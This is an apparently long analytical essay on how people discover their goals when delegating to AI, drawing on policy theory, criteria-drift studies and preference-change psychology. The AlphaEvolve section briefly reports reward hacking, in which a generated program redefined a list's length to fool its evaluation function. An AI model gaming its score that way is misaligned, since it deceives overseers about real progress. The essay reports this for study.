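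Suppose the hospital director starts with "shorten surgical waits without lowering quality" and then reads the files for next week's 60 theatre hours.

1. Some of the spinal patients are in severe pain. She adds that nobody in severe pain should wait longer than three months. Two patients are about to pass the limit, and their operations take 8 hours.
2. The hospital counts waits from the day a surgeon puts the patient on the list, but some patients waited weeks to see the surgeon. She adds that the three months run from the family doctor's referral. Five patients are now about to pass the limit, and their operations take 20 hours.
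3. One of the five has a heart condition that makes surgery too dangerous for now. She exempts patients who are not yet fit for an operation. This leaves four operations, which take 16 hours.

The limit and the referral date are both specifications because each narrows what the previous version allowed. The exemption revises her limit by permitting a delay the limit had ruled out, but the result still specifies her original goal.

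The limit reserves hours for particular patients, and she never had to decide how many cataract operations one spinal operation is worth. With a fixed exchange rate, the best list would have been all cataract operations or all spinal operations, except at the exact rate where they tie. Her goal for the other 44 hours is as vague as before.

Richardson judges a specification by how well it coheres with a person's other commitments, including their judgements about particular cases, and any of these may change in the process. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* defends a similar standard, called fit, and argues that people can apply it even to their ultimate ends, whether those are Aristotle's or Kant's. The standard is fairly permissive, however. A limit of four months might fit the director's other commitments just as well as a limit of three.

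### Choosing values and policies together

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that administrators already work out values as they go, although textbooks told them not to. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an official responsible for inflation policy. Under what he called the *root* method, the official would list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and calculate how much of one is worth how much of another. He would then compare every possible policy, from strict central control to the abolition of all public controls. Under the *branch* method, the official aims mainly at level prices, keeps a few other goals in mind, and compares a small number of policies close to the present one.

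The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a course page, contrasts the methods on these points:

| | Root method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Officials usually clarify them before analysing policies | Officials choose them while analysing policies |
| Means and ends | Ends first, then means | Too closely linked to separate |
| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the desired ends | Analysts agree on it, even if they disagree about its purpose |
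| Coverage | Every important factor | Some important outcomes, options and values left out |
| Theory | Often heavy reliance | Little or none |

Lindblom's argument about values can be illustrated by two policies that differ only in their effects on price stability and employment. One gives slightly more stable prices and the other slightly more jobs. An official choosing between them has to decide whether the extra stability is worth the jobs given up, and he decides that by picking a policy. He can do this without a general ranking of the two objectives, which would not help him much anyway because an extra job matters more when unemployment is high.

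Policies can also be objectives in themselves. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* gives the example of a city that can reduce congestion by building highways or mass transit. Many residents want one or the other regardless of its effect on traffic. In Wiggins's terms, the project they favor is a constituent of their end, though it looks like a cause.

If Lindblom is right, the director's problem is worse than premise 2 implies. The value of one more spinal operation may fall once the hospital has treated the worst cases, so a number that was right in January could be wrong by June. Keeney's method can allow for this in principle, since a decision analyst can let the weights vary with the amounts. Lindblom's remaining objection is mostly that nobody has the time and knowledge to write all of this down in advance. An AI system may be able to compare far more policies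 than his official could, but that doesn't determine what the values should be. Bendor (2015) says in *Incrementalism* that Lindblom's critique of the root method has stood up well, and that Lindblom's alternative has disappeared as a distinct approach to policy, though parts of it, such as local search and repeated adaptation, are flourishing in computer science and operations research.

James March went further than Lindblom in "The Technology of Foolishness" (1971), where he questioned the assumption that purposes exist before action and suggested that people sometimes act to find out what they might come to want. He recommended treating goals as hypotheses and making room for play, by which he meant temporarily suspending the usual rules to explore others. The players in the fruit-buying experiment were looking for values that already existed, whereas March expected experience to change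 what people value.

Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Speaking Truth to Power* (1979) that objectives depend on resources as much as the reverse. A couple looking for a house may start out wanting a large garden, then see the prices and discover that they care more about a short commute. Wildavsky also saw that this process can make objectives too modest, because organisations that keep missing a difficult objective tend to replace it with one they can reach.

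Critics of incrementalism, as Lindblom's approach came to be called, usually object that it favours existing policy. Officials who compare only small changes never ask whether the whole policy is a mistake, and they may continue to overlook people the policy has always ignored. Yehezkel Dror argued in 1964 that the method suits only situations in which present policies are broadly satisfactory and the problems and available means are fairly stable. An organisation that has just handed its scheduling to an AI system hardly meets the last condition. Lindblom replied in 1979 that small steps taken in quick succession can add up to a large change.

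That reply does not quite help a principal trying to learn her goals. If the director sees only lists that differ slightly from last year's, she may learn which small improvements she likes and never consider whether half of the operations should take place at another hospital. Keeney's advice to begin with values is better on this point because it gives her a reason to look for options nobody has shown her.

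### Agreement on principles, disagreement on cases

Lindblom noticed that people with different values can often agree on a policy. The following year, Prothro and Grigg (1960) reported in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* that people who agreed on principles disagreed about what to do. They interviewed one per cent of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They first asked about general statements, such as that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy and that minorities should be free to criticise majority decisions. Between 94.7% and 98.0% of respondents agreed with each statement.

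They also asked about ten applications of these principles. Agreement did not reach 90% on any of the ten, and on six the voters of both towns were closer to an even split than to unanimity. Majorities in both towns thought that only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on tax-supported projects, and that a legally elected Communist should not be allowed to take office as mayor. At least 94.7% of the voters had endorsed an equal chance for every citizen to influence policy, so well over two-fifths must have accepted that principle and still wanted to keep non-taxpayers out of the referendum.

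The principles may not have been underspecified. Prothro and Grigg point out that non-taxpayers are citizens and that a referendum on public projects concerns government policy, so the principle as worded settles the case, but the voters rejected the result. Some may have had an unstated exception in mind, and others may never have thought the principle through. The item about the American Medical Association is a better example of underspecification. Prothro and Grigg took equal influence to imply that the association may urge doctors to vote as a bloc, but someone could reasonably think that bloc voting gives doctors more than equal influence.

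If a goal doesn't settle a case, the agent has to add something to the goal before it can act. If the goal settles the case in a way the principal would reject, an agent that follows her words will do what she asked and still displease her, and it may have no sign that anything is wrong.

Education made the largest difference to the answers, even after Prothro and Grigg controlled for income and town. They attributed this to educated people being more familiar with what democratic principles logically imply. If so, people can learn some of the implications of their principles without making the decisions themselves. Still, 75.8% of the highly educated in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee favoured the taxpayer restriction. McClosky (1964), in *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics*, found a similar gap between principle and application in national data, with politically active people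 applying the principles more consistently than the general public. Practice with real cases might explain that difference, but politically active people also tend to be better educated.

The survey is also limited as evidence for the argument about delegation because the voters judged cases described to them rather than deciding real ones. In Tallahassee, 42% said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a few months earlier, a Black candidate had campaigned actively for the office, and white residents had made no effort to obstruct him. The general principle matched people's behavior better than their opinions about the specific case did. It was also the better principle, and few people would want an agent to rewrite it to match those opinions.

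### Who may complete the goal

Even if a goal has to be specified case by case, the principal may not have to see the cases. Judges decide what vague statutes require, and trustees do the same with the instructions of people who have died. A deputy who had worked with the director for years might add the three-month limit on her behalf, and she might agree that it was exactly what she meant. An AI system with a good record of her past judgements could perhaps do this too. Her stated goal would still be underspecified, but the gap would matter much less because a faithful interpreter would have filled it as she would have.

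One reply is that whoever specifies an end exercises authority over it. If only one specification fits the director's commitments, the interpreter is working out what she is already committed to, but if three months and four fit equally well, the interpreter chooses, and the goal becomes partly the interpreter's. Richardson likewise argued in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) that government agencies carrying out vague statutes end up deciding the ends of policy as well as the means. To address the same worry, American constitutional law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power, but the courts have almost never struck down a statute for lacking one.

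The reply has force, but it changes the complaint from principals failing to learn what they want to someone else deciding it for them. People often accept that, as when a patient asks a surgeon to use her judgement. A principal who authorises an agent to fill in the rest of her goal has used her authority, and she keeps it if she can see what the agent added and remove it. To do that, she needs to know the goal's clauses, which could be far fewer than the decisions. The director could read "nobody in severe pain waits longer than three months" in a few seconds and change the number.

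It is less certain that she would know she wanted to change it. A clause is a general statement, and the voters in Ann Arbor and Tallahassee accepted general statements but rejected applications of them. She might need to see a few cases with each clause, as in methods that develop policies from cases. In a long delegation chain, she would also need every agent to report its additions to her. Otherwise each agent could add a reasonable clause to its instruction, and the last one might pursue a much narrower goal than hers even though none had disobeyed.

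## What people learn about their aims from seeing AI outputs

The usual advice to software engineers in the 1970s was to specify fully what a program should do before deciding how to build it. William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued in "On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation" (1982) that nobody can keep to this order. Building a system reveals limits and consequences that the people who specified it did not foresee, and they change the specification in response.

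In "Prototyping Versus Specifying" (1984), Barry Boehm, Terence Gray and Thomas Seewaldt compared the two approaches by having seven teams write the same small program. Four teams wrote a specification first, while three built a rough working version, or prototype, and revised it. The prototyping teams' programs performed about as well, with about 40% less code and 45% less effort. They were easier to learn and use but somewhat weaker in functionality and robustness, and the specifying teams produced more coherent designs. Seven teams are too few to settle much, and the experiment compared the programs rather than what anyone had learned about their aims. Still, the prototyping teams did better on ease of use, which people find hard to judge from a description.

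A language model can produce a draft in seconds, so researchers can now watch people's standards change within a single sitting.

### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *criteria drift* for a change in a person's standards caused by judging particular outputs. The paper presents EvalGen, a tool for developers who need to check more of a language model's answers than they can read. EvalGen suggests criteria in plain language, such as a maximum length, and writes several automatic checks for each one. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of the answers as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

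Nine practitioners who had built products on language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. All but one used the assigned task, in which a model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them, without treating hashtags as names. The participants discovered their criteria by grading the answers, even though they needed criteria to grade them.

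Shankar and colleagues describe two kinds of drift and list the same five participants for both. In the first, people added a criterion when they saw a type of bad answer they had not thought of. In the second, they reinterpreted an existing criterion. For example, two participants began by requiring every item the model extracted to be a proper noun, and they marked down any answer that broke this rule. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

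All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags in the answers, but two of them meant different things by it. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model should not extract Nike at all. The other wanted Nike extracted without the symbol. EvalGen generated the same check for both, which looked for the symbol, so it matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. The first participant had worked out what the rule meant to them only after grading several answers.

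A study of nine people in 40-minute sessions cannot establish the paper's conclusion that it is impossible to determine criteria completely before judging outputs. The study also had no comparison group that spent the same time thinking about the task without seeing outputs. But eight of the nine participants said that the criteria EvalGen suggested, which a language model had derived from the task's instructions, reflected what they wanted. Bond, Carlson and Keeney similarly found that people recognise objectives they had missed when they see them on a list. Much of what the participants wanted could therefore be identified without grading, and grading seems to have added mainly exceptions and definitions.

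One participant, whose criteria had changed, also twice marked an answer as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad. An AI agent that learned from such marks would learn a standard the person had already given up.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle if people graded for longer, because their participants were adapting their criteria to the behaviour of one model, and new behaviour would presumably prompt new changes. They compare the situation to a court, where the law never quite settles because new cases keep arriving. Their study could not test whether criteria would settle, because each person took part in one session and only three reopened the tool to revise their criteria.

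Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) later found a similar pattern in *Who's Keeping Score?*. They watched 12 practitioners use a language model to score things such as essays, job applications and the condition of patients in a mass-casualty exercise. The practitioners discovered their criteria piecemeal as they read the scores, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. Another noticed that job candidates with a score of 8 had a certain kind of database experience that candidates with a 9 or 10 lacked, which nobody could have seen from a single score. The hospital director might likewise learn little from reading one theatre list and much more from comparing several. In response to what they saw, Chopra and colleagues built a system that works out scoring criteria from the records and presents them for the user to edit, which would save users from discovering each one themselves.

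### Learning or overfitting

A change of standards is not necessarily an improvement. The participants who relaxed their rule from "all" to "most" may have learned that the original was stricter than they needed. Or they may have lowered their standard to match what the model could do, much as the organisations Wildavsky described replaced difficult objectives with ones they could reach.

This worry is central to *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026). The study, first posted in 2024, involved five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's services. Each participant read three requests to a language model, such as one for advice on losing weight, and spent about ten minutes per request writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers from different models and spent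 about fifteen minutes revising or adding to their criteria.

The experts wrote about half of their criteria before seeing any answers. From the request alone, dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein, and teachers named the solution steps that a hint should mention. The criteria they added after reading the answers were often about other subjects. The dietitians had written none about whether an answer was easy to understand or about visual layout, and they then added an average of 4.2 and 1.4 each. Their criteria about asking the user follow-up questions mostly came earlier, with an average of 2.6 before they saw the answers and 0.6 afterwards.

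People wrote some of the new criteria in response to mistakes. One dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended diets she considered harmful. She already disapproved of them, but she learned that a model might recommend them and that her instructions had to forbid it. She improved her stated goal, probably without changing her aims.

Other new criteria closely mirrored the answers people had seen. After one answer opened by saying that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian required answers to say "right away" whether a product was ideal. Experts' and lay people's criteria became more alike at this stage because both groups were describing features of the same answers. Szymanski and colleagues also had five language models write criteria, and those criteria tended to mirror the answers too. The researchers compare this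 to *overfitting* in machine learning, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They ask how much criteria drift is genuine and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw.

Their study cannot separate the two. Everyone in a field read the same answers, nobody got the extra fifteen minutes without reading them, and the researchers did not test whether the later criteria led to better judgements. However, one detail counts against the simplest form of the worry. After reading the same explanations of quadratic equations, two teachers added different criteria about the discriminant, the part of the formula that shows how many real solutions there are. One added that an answer should not describe what the discriminant does, and the other that an answer should cover what it implies. The explanations drew both teachers' attention to the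 discriminant but did not determine what they thought about it.

If this is typical, outputs have more influence over which questions people consider than over how they answer them. That is still a lot of influence, because the director may never consider a question that her theatre lists do not raise.

A better test would show two groups different outputs for the same task, let each group revise its criteria, and then have both judge a third set. If each group's revised criteria fitted its own set but predicted its judgements of the third set poorly, the groups would have overfitted. If they predicted those judgements better than the original criteria did, the groups would have learned something more general. Repeating the test some weeks later would show whether the revisions last.

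Szymanski and colleagues advise experts to write their criteria before seeing any output, as teachers write a marking scheme before reading students' work. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers revise their marking schemes as they read. Experts can write their criteria first and still revise them later. If the director writes down a three-month limit for patients in severe pain before she sees any lists, then wants a four-month limit once she has seen what the system can achieve, she will notice that her limit has changed and can ask herself why.

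### Changing the problem while solving it

The longest of these studies, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), followed 11 academic mathematicians for three months as they used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for solutions by repeatedly rewriting a computer program. The user describes the problem, supplies a simple starting program and writes an evaluation function that scores each new program. AlphaEvolve then produces variants for hours or days and builds on those that score well. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 210 each, and published several papers on their findings.

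Bäuerle and colleagues call the process they observed *intentmaking*, which they define as discovering, framing and refining a problem specification by interacting with an AI system. Most of the mathematicians began with a brief description and expected to correct it. One deliberately avoided thinking too long about what the system should do, because seeing its guess and then fixing it seemed easier.

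In one case, a mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes as possible. (A hyperplane is a flat surface that divides a space in two, as a line divides a page.) AlphaEvolve found the easy solutions and then stopped making progress. A member of the DeepMind team suspected that the score gave AlphaEvolve too little guidance because it didn't show whether a failed attempt was close. The mathematician asked whether a solution with six hyperplanes could get partial credit for being close to one with five. They could reward solutions that cut most of the edges, but the mathematician warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting all of them. They discussed allowing incomplete solutions but penalising every missed edge heavily.

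The size of the penalty determines whether an incomplete solution can score better than a complete one. Suppose that a lower score is better and that the score is *h* + *Pm*, where *h* is the number of hyperplanes, *m* is the share of edges they miss and *P* is the penalty. Six hyperplanes that cut every edge score 6. Five that miss 2% of the edges score 5.2 if *P* is 10, which is better than the complete solution. If *P* is 100, they score 7, which is worse, but reducing the misses to 1.5% improves the score to 6.5, so the search can still detect progress. With the same penalty, however, five hyperplanes that miss only 0.5% score 5.5, which is again better than the complete solution. If the figure has *N* edges, the smallest possible miss is 1/*N*, so *P* must be greater than *N* to ensure that five hyperplanes that miss any edges always score worse than six that cut them all.

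The mathematician wanted to cut all the edges both before and after this exchange, and changed only the goal they gave the machine. Earlier in AlphaEvolve's development, in-house specialists also changed their request without changing their aim. They were working on kissing numbers, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. They got better results when they asked AlphaEvolve for a search procedure that would improve an arrangement of points within a time limit, instead of asking for the arrangement itself.

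Many other revisions were responses to *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score without making progress on the problem. One program redefined the length of a list so that the evaluation function would give it a high score. The mathematician had presumably never wanted such a program, but had not thought to rule it out.

Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish between learning about the mathematical problem and learning about the system's behaviour, which they compare to calibrating a laboratory instrument. This is close to Braga and Starmer's distinction between value learning and institutional learning, except that mathematicians learn facts about the problem, which may or may not change what they want. The published examples mostly concern the system's behaviour. Users often knew before they started what an interesting answer would look like, in one case a value near −0.5, and watched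 whether the search was approaching it.

The study gives good evidence that even experts write goals that need many corrections, and that they see what to correct by looking at results, but little evidence that mathematicians discover what they ultimately want this way. It also had no comparison group, and most of the researchers worked for the company that built the system. The participants had no strict limits on computing time, so they could start with a vague goal and correct it later.

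### A model of people who do not yet know what they want

The studies so far describe what people did, but Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, offer a formal model of how seeing options could help someone discover a preference, which they used to train language models. In their opening example, a user asks for an essay about a hard lesson, finds the first draft wrong without knowing why, and asks for "a unique tone". The assistant asks what kind, and the user cannot say. After one later draft seems too emotional and the next too distant, the user gradually realises that the essay should reveal something personal but with restraint.

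In the model, a user's possible wishes, called intents, form trees that run from general to specific. One tree might start with a poem that includes an animal, branch to a pet, and from there to a cat and to an indoor setting. Let *I*(*t*) be the set of intents that the user has discovered by turn *t* of the conversation, and let *R*(*t*) be the undiscovered intents directly below them in the tree. A user who knows that they want a pet can next discover that they want a cat, but cannot discover that they want a tabby until they know about the cat. If *E*(*t*) is the set of intents that the assistant's response asks about directly or satisfies, the update rule is:

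*I*(*t* + 1) = *I*(*t*) ∪ (*R*(*t*) ∩ *E*(*t*))

In words, the user keeps every intent they already had and adds any intent that was within reach and that the response touched on. A further rule says that users can state only the intents they have discovered. For a user who knows only that the poem needs a pet, and who would prefer a cat, the effects are:

| Assistant's response | Effect on the user |
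|---|---|
| Asks what kind of pet the user wants | None, because the user does not know yet |
| Asks whether the pet should be a cat | The user discovers that they want a cat |
| Writes a draft about a cat | The user discovers the same thing, and the draft satisfies it |
| Writes a draft about a dog | The user may get closer to discovering it |

A clarifying question therefore works as well as a draft if it names the right option, but an open question fails. This matters for premise 4 because, if the model is right, a principal needs to encounter specific possibilities, but the agent could name them in a question without making or showing any decision.

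The last row of the table shows how near misses count. Each intent has a threshold that the program draws at random between 0 and 1, and each related but wrong option counts for 0.25. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6. A response that offers a dog and a rabbit scores 0.5, which is too low to reach the threshold but lowers it to 0.1. If the next response offers a hamster, its 0.25 exceeds the threshold, and "cat" moves from undiscovered to emerging. The user can now hint at a smaller, more domestic animal but needs more prompting before they can ask for a cat.

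Kim and colleagues built the trees by having a language model list the specific features of existing stories, articles and drawings and then make them vaguer step by step. They had another language model play the user and rewarded the assistant for each intent that this simulated user discovered, minus a small penalty for long responses. They measured the share of intents that users discovered within five turns, excluding intents that every assistant uncovered or that none did. Among assistants based on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the best earlier assistant scored 38.2% in creative writing and the version with the fullest training scored 42.4%. In drawing, the figures were 45.6% and 51.6%. Training brought no gain in technical writing, where the untrained model scored 49.1% and the trained one 49.0%.

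These results show that training can produce an assistant that does better under the rules of the simulation, but not that people discover their preferences this way, because the simulated users follow the update rule by design. This design also limits what can be concluded from the poor results of CollabLLM, an assistant trained mainly to ask clarifying questions. It scored 37.3% in creative writing, slightly below the untrained model, but the simulated users could not have answered an open question about an undiscovered intent. The first assistant kept its advantage when the researchers changed several settings and used other language models to play the users, but those users still discovered their intents in essentially the same way.

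The model also assumes that users' goals exist before the conversation, since each simulated user's final wishes come from a work that was already finished. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may instead construct their intents during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting.

They then tested the assistant on 75 people, who each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of another small model, Qwen3. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary version and 72% for a version instructed to help users discover what they wanted. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between the trained and ordinary versions was one person out of 25. Users of the trained version also finished sooner and were happier with their writing.

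The study did not measure whether people discovered their own goals. The researchers could have compared what people said they wanted at the start with what they wanted at the end, or checked whether they still preferred the finished piece a week later. Some participants said the trained assistant had anticipated what they were thinking. They may have recognised a preference they already had, or they may have adopted a suggestion they liked, since AI suggestions can change what people think.

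Another assumption is that users never drop an intent once they have discovered it. Kim and colleagues checked this in the 75 conversations and found a genuine reversal in only four, such as a user who asked for free verse and later wanted rhyme. They may have missed some, because they hand-checked only the likely reversals that a language model had picked out. More importantly, the task took participants about 15 minutes on average, and checking only the conversations cannot detect preferences that fade afterwards, as many did in the job-choice experiments by Simon and colleagues.

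### From drafts to an organisation's aims

People in these studies could usually judge quickly what they saw. They could read a whole poem on the screen, and the mathematicians had scores and pictures of their results. A theatre list shows the director which operations will take place but not how much pain they will relieve, and she may wait six months to find out. She also gets far fewer attempts. Each mathematician ran as many experiments in three months as she would see weekly lists in about four years. A bad list can also leave fifteen people in pain for longer, while a bad draft wastes a few minutes of its reader's time.

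The studies also dealt mostly with standards for a good output, which are only part of a person's aims. None of Shankar's participants is reported to have changed their mind about why anyone would want names extracted from tweets. But the line between such standards and a person's other aims is not always sharp. The word "quality" in the director's instruction is as open to interpretation as the rule about hashtags was, and seeing a list that puts the patients in most pain last might prompt her to say what she means by it.

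This seems the lesson most likely to carry over from the studies to the hospital. An experienced director, like the dietitians, could probably write down many of her substantive standards in advance. From seeing lists, she would learn which words were ambiguous and which prohibitions she had taken for granted. It is less certain that she would learn how many cataract operations are worth one spinal operation, because none of these studies tested whether people arrive at a stable exchange rate between values.

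An organisation's aims also usually belong to several people. Some of Shankar's participants wanted colleagues such as product managers to grade the answers too, and the paper warns that graders may disagree. A hospital board may have adopted a vague goal because everyone could accept it. If its members look at the same lists, one may discover that he cares most about the number of patients treated and another that she cares most about severe pain. Both would know their own aims better, but the board would lose the agreement that let it give the system a goal.

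The organisation will probably replace its AI system more than once over several years. Shankar and colleagues expect a change of model to cause new criteria drift, because people's criteria depend partly on the outputs they were judging. A rule that nobody in severe pain should wait longer than three months would still make sense under a new system. The director might no longer need a rule she added because the old system kept double-booking surgeons. The new system could also make mistakes that none of her rules cover. If she has noted why she added each rule, she can tell which rules express her aims and which only corrected the old software.

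## Whether concrete decisions inform goals or distort them

A principal who revises her goal after seeing cases may have learned something or been misled. The studies of criteria drift don't settle which, because nobody tested whether the revised criteria led to better judgements than the original ones. The argument about delegation depends on revised goals usually being better. If seeing decisions distorts goals about as often as it improves them, a principal loses much less by governing through goals than the argument implies.

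### How choosing changes preferences

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let each choose one of two as a gift, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. The women tended to rate the appliance they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. Psychologists call this *spreading of alternatives*. The usual explanation was *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of having given up something attractive, which people reduce by deciding that it was less attractive than they had thought. If that is right, a hospital director who picks the spinal list will think better of it because she picked it, and her next goal will partly reflect her past choices.

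Researchers used Brehm's *free-choice* design for half a century before *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that it produces spreading even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's lasting liking for a toaster is 7.4 out of 10 and for a radio 6.6, but at first she happens to rate both at 7. She will probably choose the toaster. Her second ratings will on average be 7.4 and 6.6, so the toaster seems to have gained 0.4 points and the radio to have lost 0.4. But her choice only revealed a difference that the first ratings had missed. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated 10,000 such experiments with fixed preferences and got the pattern that dissonance theory predicts, including more spreading after hard choices than after easy ones.

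The same mistake affected an experiment with four-year-olds. The children chose between two stickers they had rated equally, A and B, and those who chose A then chose between B and a third equally rated sticker, C. The experimenters expected 50% to take B. Only 37% did, and they concluded that rejecting B had made it less attractive. Chen and Risen point out that a child who prefers A to B must rank the stickers ABC, ACB or CAB, and C beats B in two of these three rankings. About a third of the children should therefore take B even if their preferences never change.

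To measure the effect of choosing, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half of the students chose before the second ranking, and their chosen and rejected prints moved 2.20 places further apart. The others chose after the second ranking, yet the prints they later chose and rejected had already moved 1.75 places further apart. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose, and the figures were 1.94 and 0.94, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later argued that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is wrong as stated, although they could recover part of the result, and the movement measured before students chose does not depend on the proof.

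Later researchers designed experiments that avoid the artefact. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such experiments, with 2,191 participants, and estimated an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign of publication bias. The estimate is close to the gap in Chen and Risen's second experiment, which works out at 0.38 standard deviations. So choosing does seem to change preferences, though by much less than the original design suggested. The effect may depend on the kind of choice. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment, with real incentives, that found no such effect in decisions under risk.

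An effect of this size probably would not make the director prefer a list she had thought much worse. But if she was almost indifferent between the two lists, picking one could make it look like the right policy.

### Choice blindness

People can also come to prefer an option they never chose. *Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that the outcome of a choice differs from what one picked. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) used a card trick on 40 participants to test whether choice blindness affects later preferences.

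1. The experimenter shows the participant photographs of two faces for four seconds. On some trials she has hidden a card with the opposite face behind each one.
2. She lays the cards face down, and the participant points to the face he finds more attractive.
3. On a trick trial, she slides him the hidden card, which shows the face he rejected.
4. He picks it up, explains why he preferred it, and rates both faces.
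5. After 15 pairs, three of them with swaps, he chooses from every pair again without any tricks, and then rates the faces one at a time.

Participants noticed 11% of the swaps immediately and another 9% when they saw their original choice again to rate it. At the end, they claimed to have noticed a further 13%. In the second round, they repeated their original choice 93.3% of the time after ordinary trials and 56.6% of the time after swaps. After swaps they had not noticed, they repeated it 43.8% of the time, so they chose the face they had originally rejected more often than not. Chen and Risen's artefact cannot explain this, because the participants' real choices had favoured the other face.

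Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found something similar with political opinions, where people have more at stake than in choosing between photographs of strangers. They asked 140 people at Lund University to mark on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 policies, such as returning Swedish schools to state control. An experimenter then went through four answers with each person, two of which the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. All the participants read these answers aloud, and half also had to explain them. Everyone could press a button to change an answer, but participants corrected only half of the false ones.

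The participants rated the same policies again a few minutes later and about a week later. Their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these findings. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the false answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not. Strandberg and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Taya and colleagues in which false feedback about faces changed preferences at first but had no effect a week later. Arguing for a position may help the change last.

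### When the agent made the decision

These experiments suggest that a principal who sees an agent's decision may adopt the agent's preference, even if the agent doesn't intend this. Suppose the director answered a vague question about pain in March, and the AI system inferred that *w*, the relief from one spinal operation relative to one cataract operation, was 3. In June, it shows her a list of cataract operations labelled "based on your priorities". She doesn't remember exactly what she said, so she approves the list. If the hospital also requires her to record her reasons, she is in much the same position as the participants in Lund who had to explain answers they had not given. Requiring a written justification is normally a safeguard, but here it could lead her to adopt the system's guess as her own opinion.

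However, people seem to adopt a choice this way only if they think it was theirs. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had 21 people rate 80 holiday destinations and then choose between pairs of names that supposedly flashed on a screen too quickly to read. The screen actually showed meaningless symbols, and people saw which destinations they had "chosen" only afterwards. They then rated those destinations slightly higher than before. In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, the computer openly made the choice, and ratings of the selected destinations did not rise.

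The groups were small, the choices were hypothetical, and the increase was only about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Still, the result suggests that the director is safer if the system presents its decisions as its own instead of attributing them to her. It also complicates Chang's advice that people should make hard choices themselves, because making a choice may commit the director to a value, as Chang hopes, but may also lead her to overrate whichever option she happened to take.

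### Vivid cases

Details about particular people can distort goals too. According to research on the *identifiable victim effect*, people give more to help one identified person than to help many people they know only as a number. In an experiment that Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic published in 2007, participants gave an average of $2.38 out of $5 to a charity after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. But the effect may not be reliable. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated another experiment from the same article with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

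Even if the effect is real, larger gifts to Rokia do not show which group made the mistake, because the people who read only statistics may have cared too little. A 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues is easier to interpret. Students listened to an interview with a terminally ill child and could then move her up a charity's waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About a third of those told to listen objectively moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt. Her claim was no stronger than before, but the students had heard from her and not from the other children. The director would be in the same position if she read the fifteen spinal patients' files and none of the sixty cataract patients' files.

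People also judge a case differently depending on what they see alongside it. In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered, on average, $24 for the first or $20 for the second. People who saw both offered $19 for the first and $27 for the second. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they have something to compare it with.

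If the director reviews one theatre list at a time, she will probably react to things she can judge on their own, such as a cancelled operation. She may overlook how much relief the list produces per hour, because that means little without another list to compare it with. Comparing lists would help, but it could also make her care about small differences that no patient would notice, since each patient experiences only one operation.

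### The case for rules fixed in advance

An old remedy for partiality is to agree on a rule before anyone knows whom it will help. The philosopher John Rawls built a theory of justice on a similar idea. He asked which principles people would choose from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own place in society.

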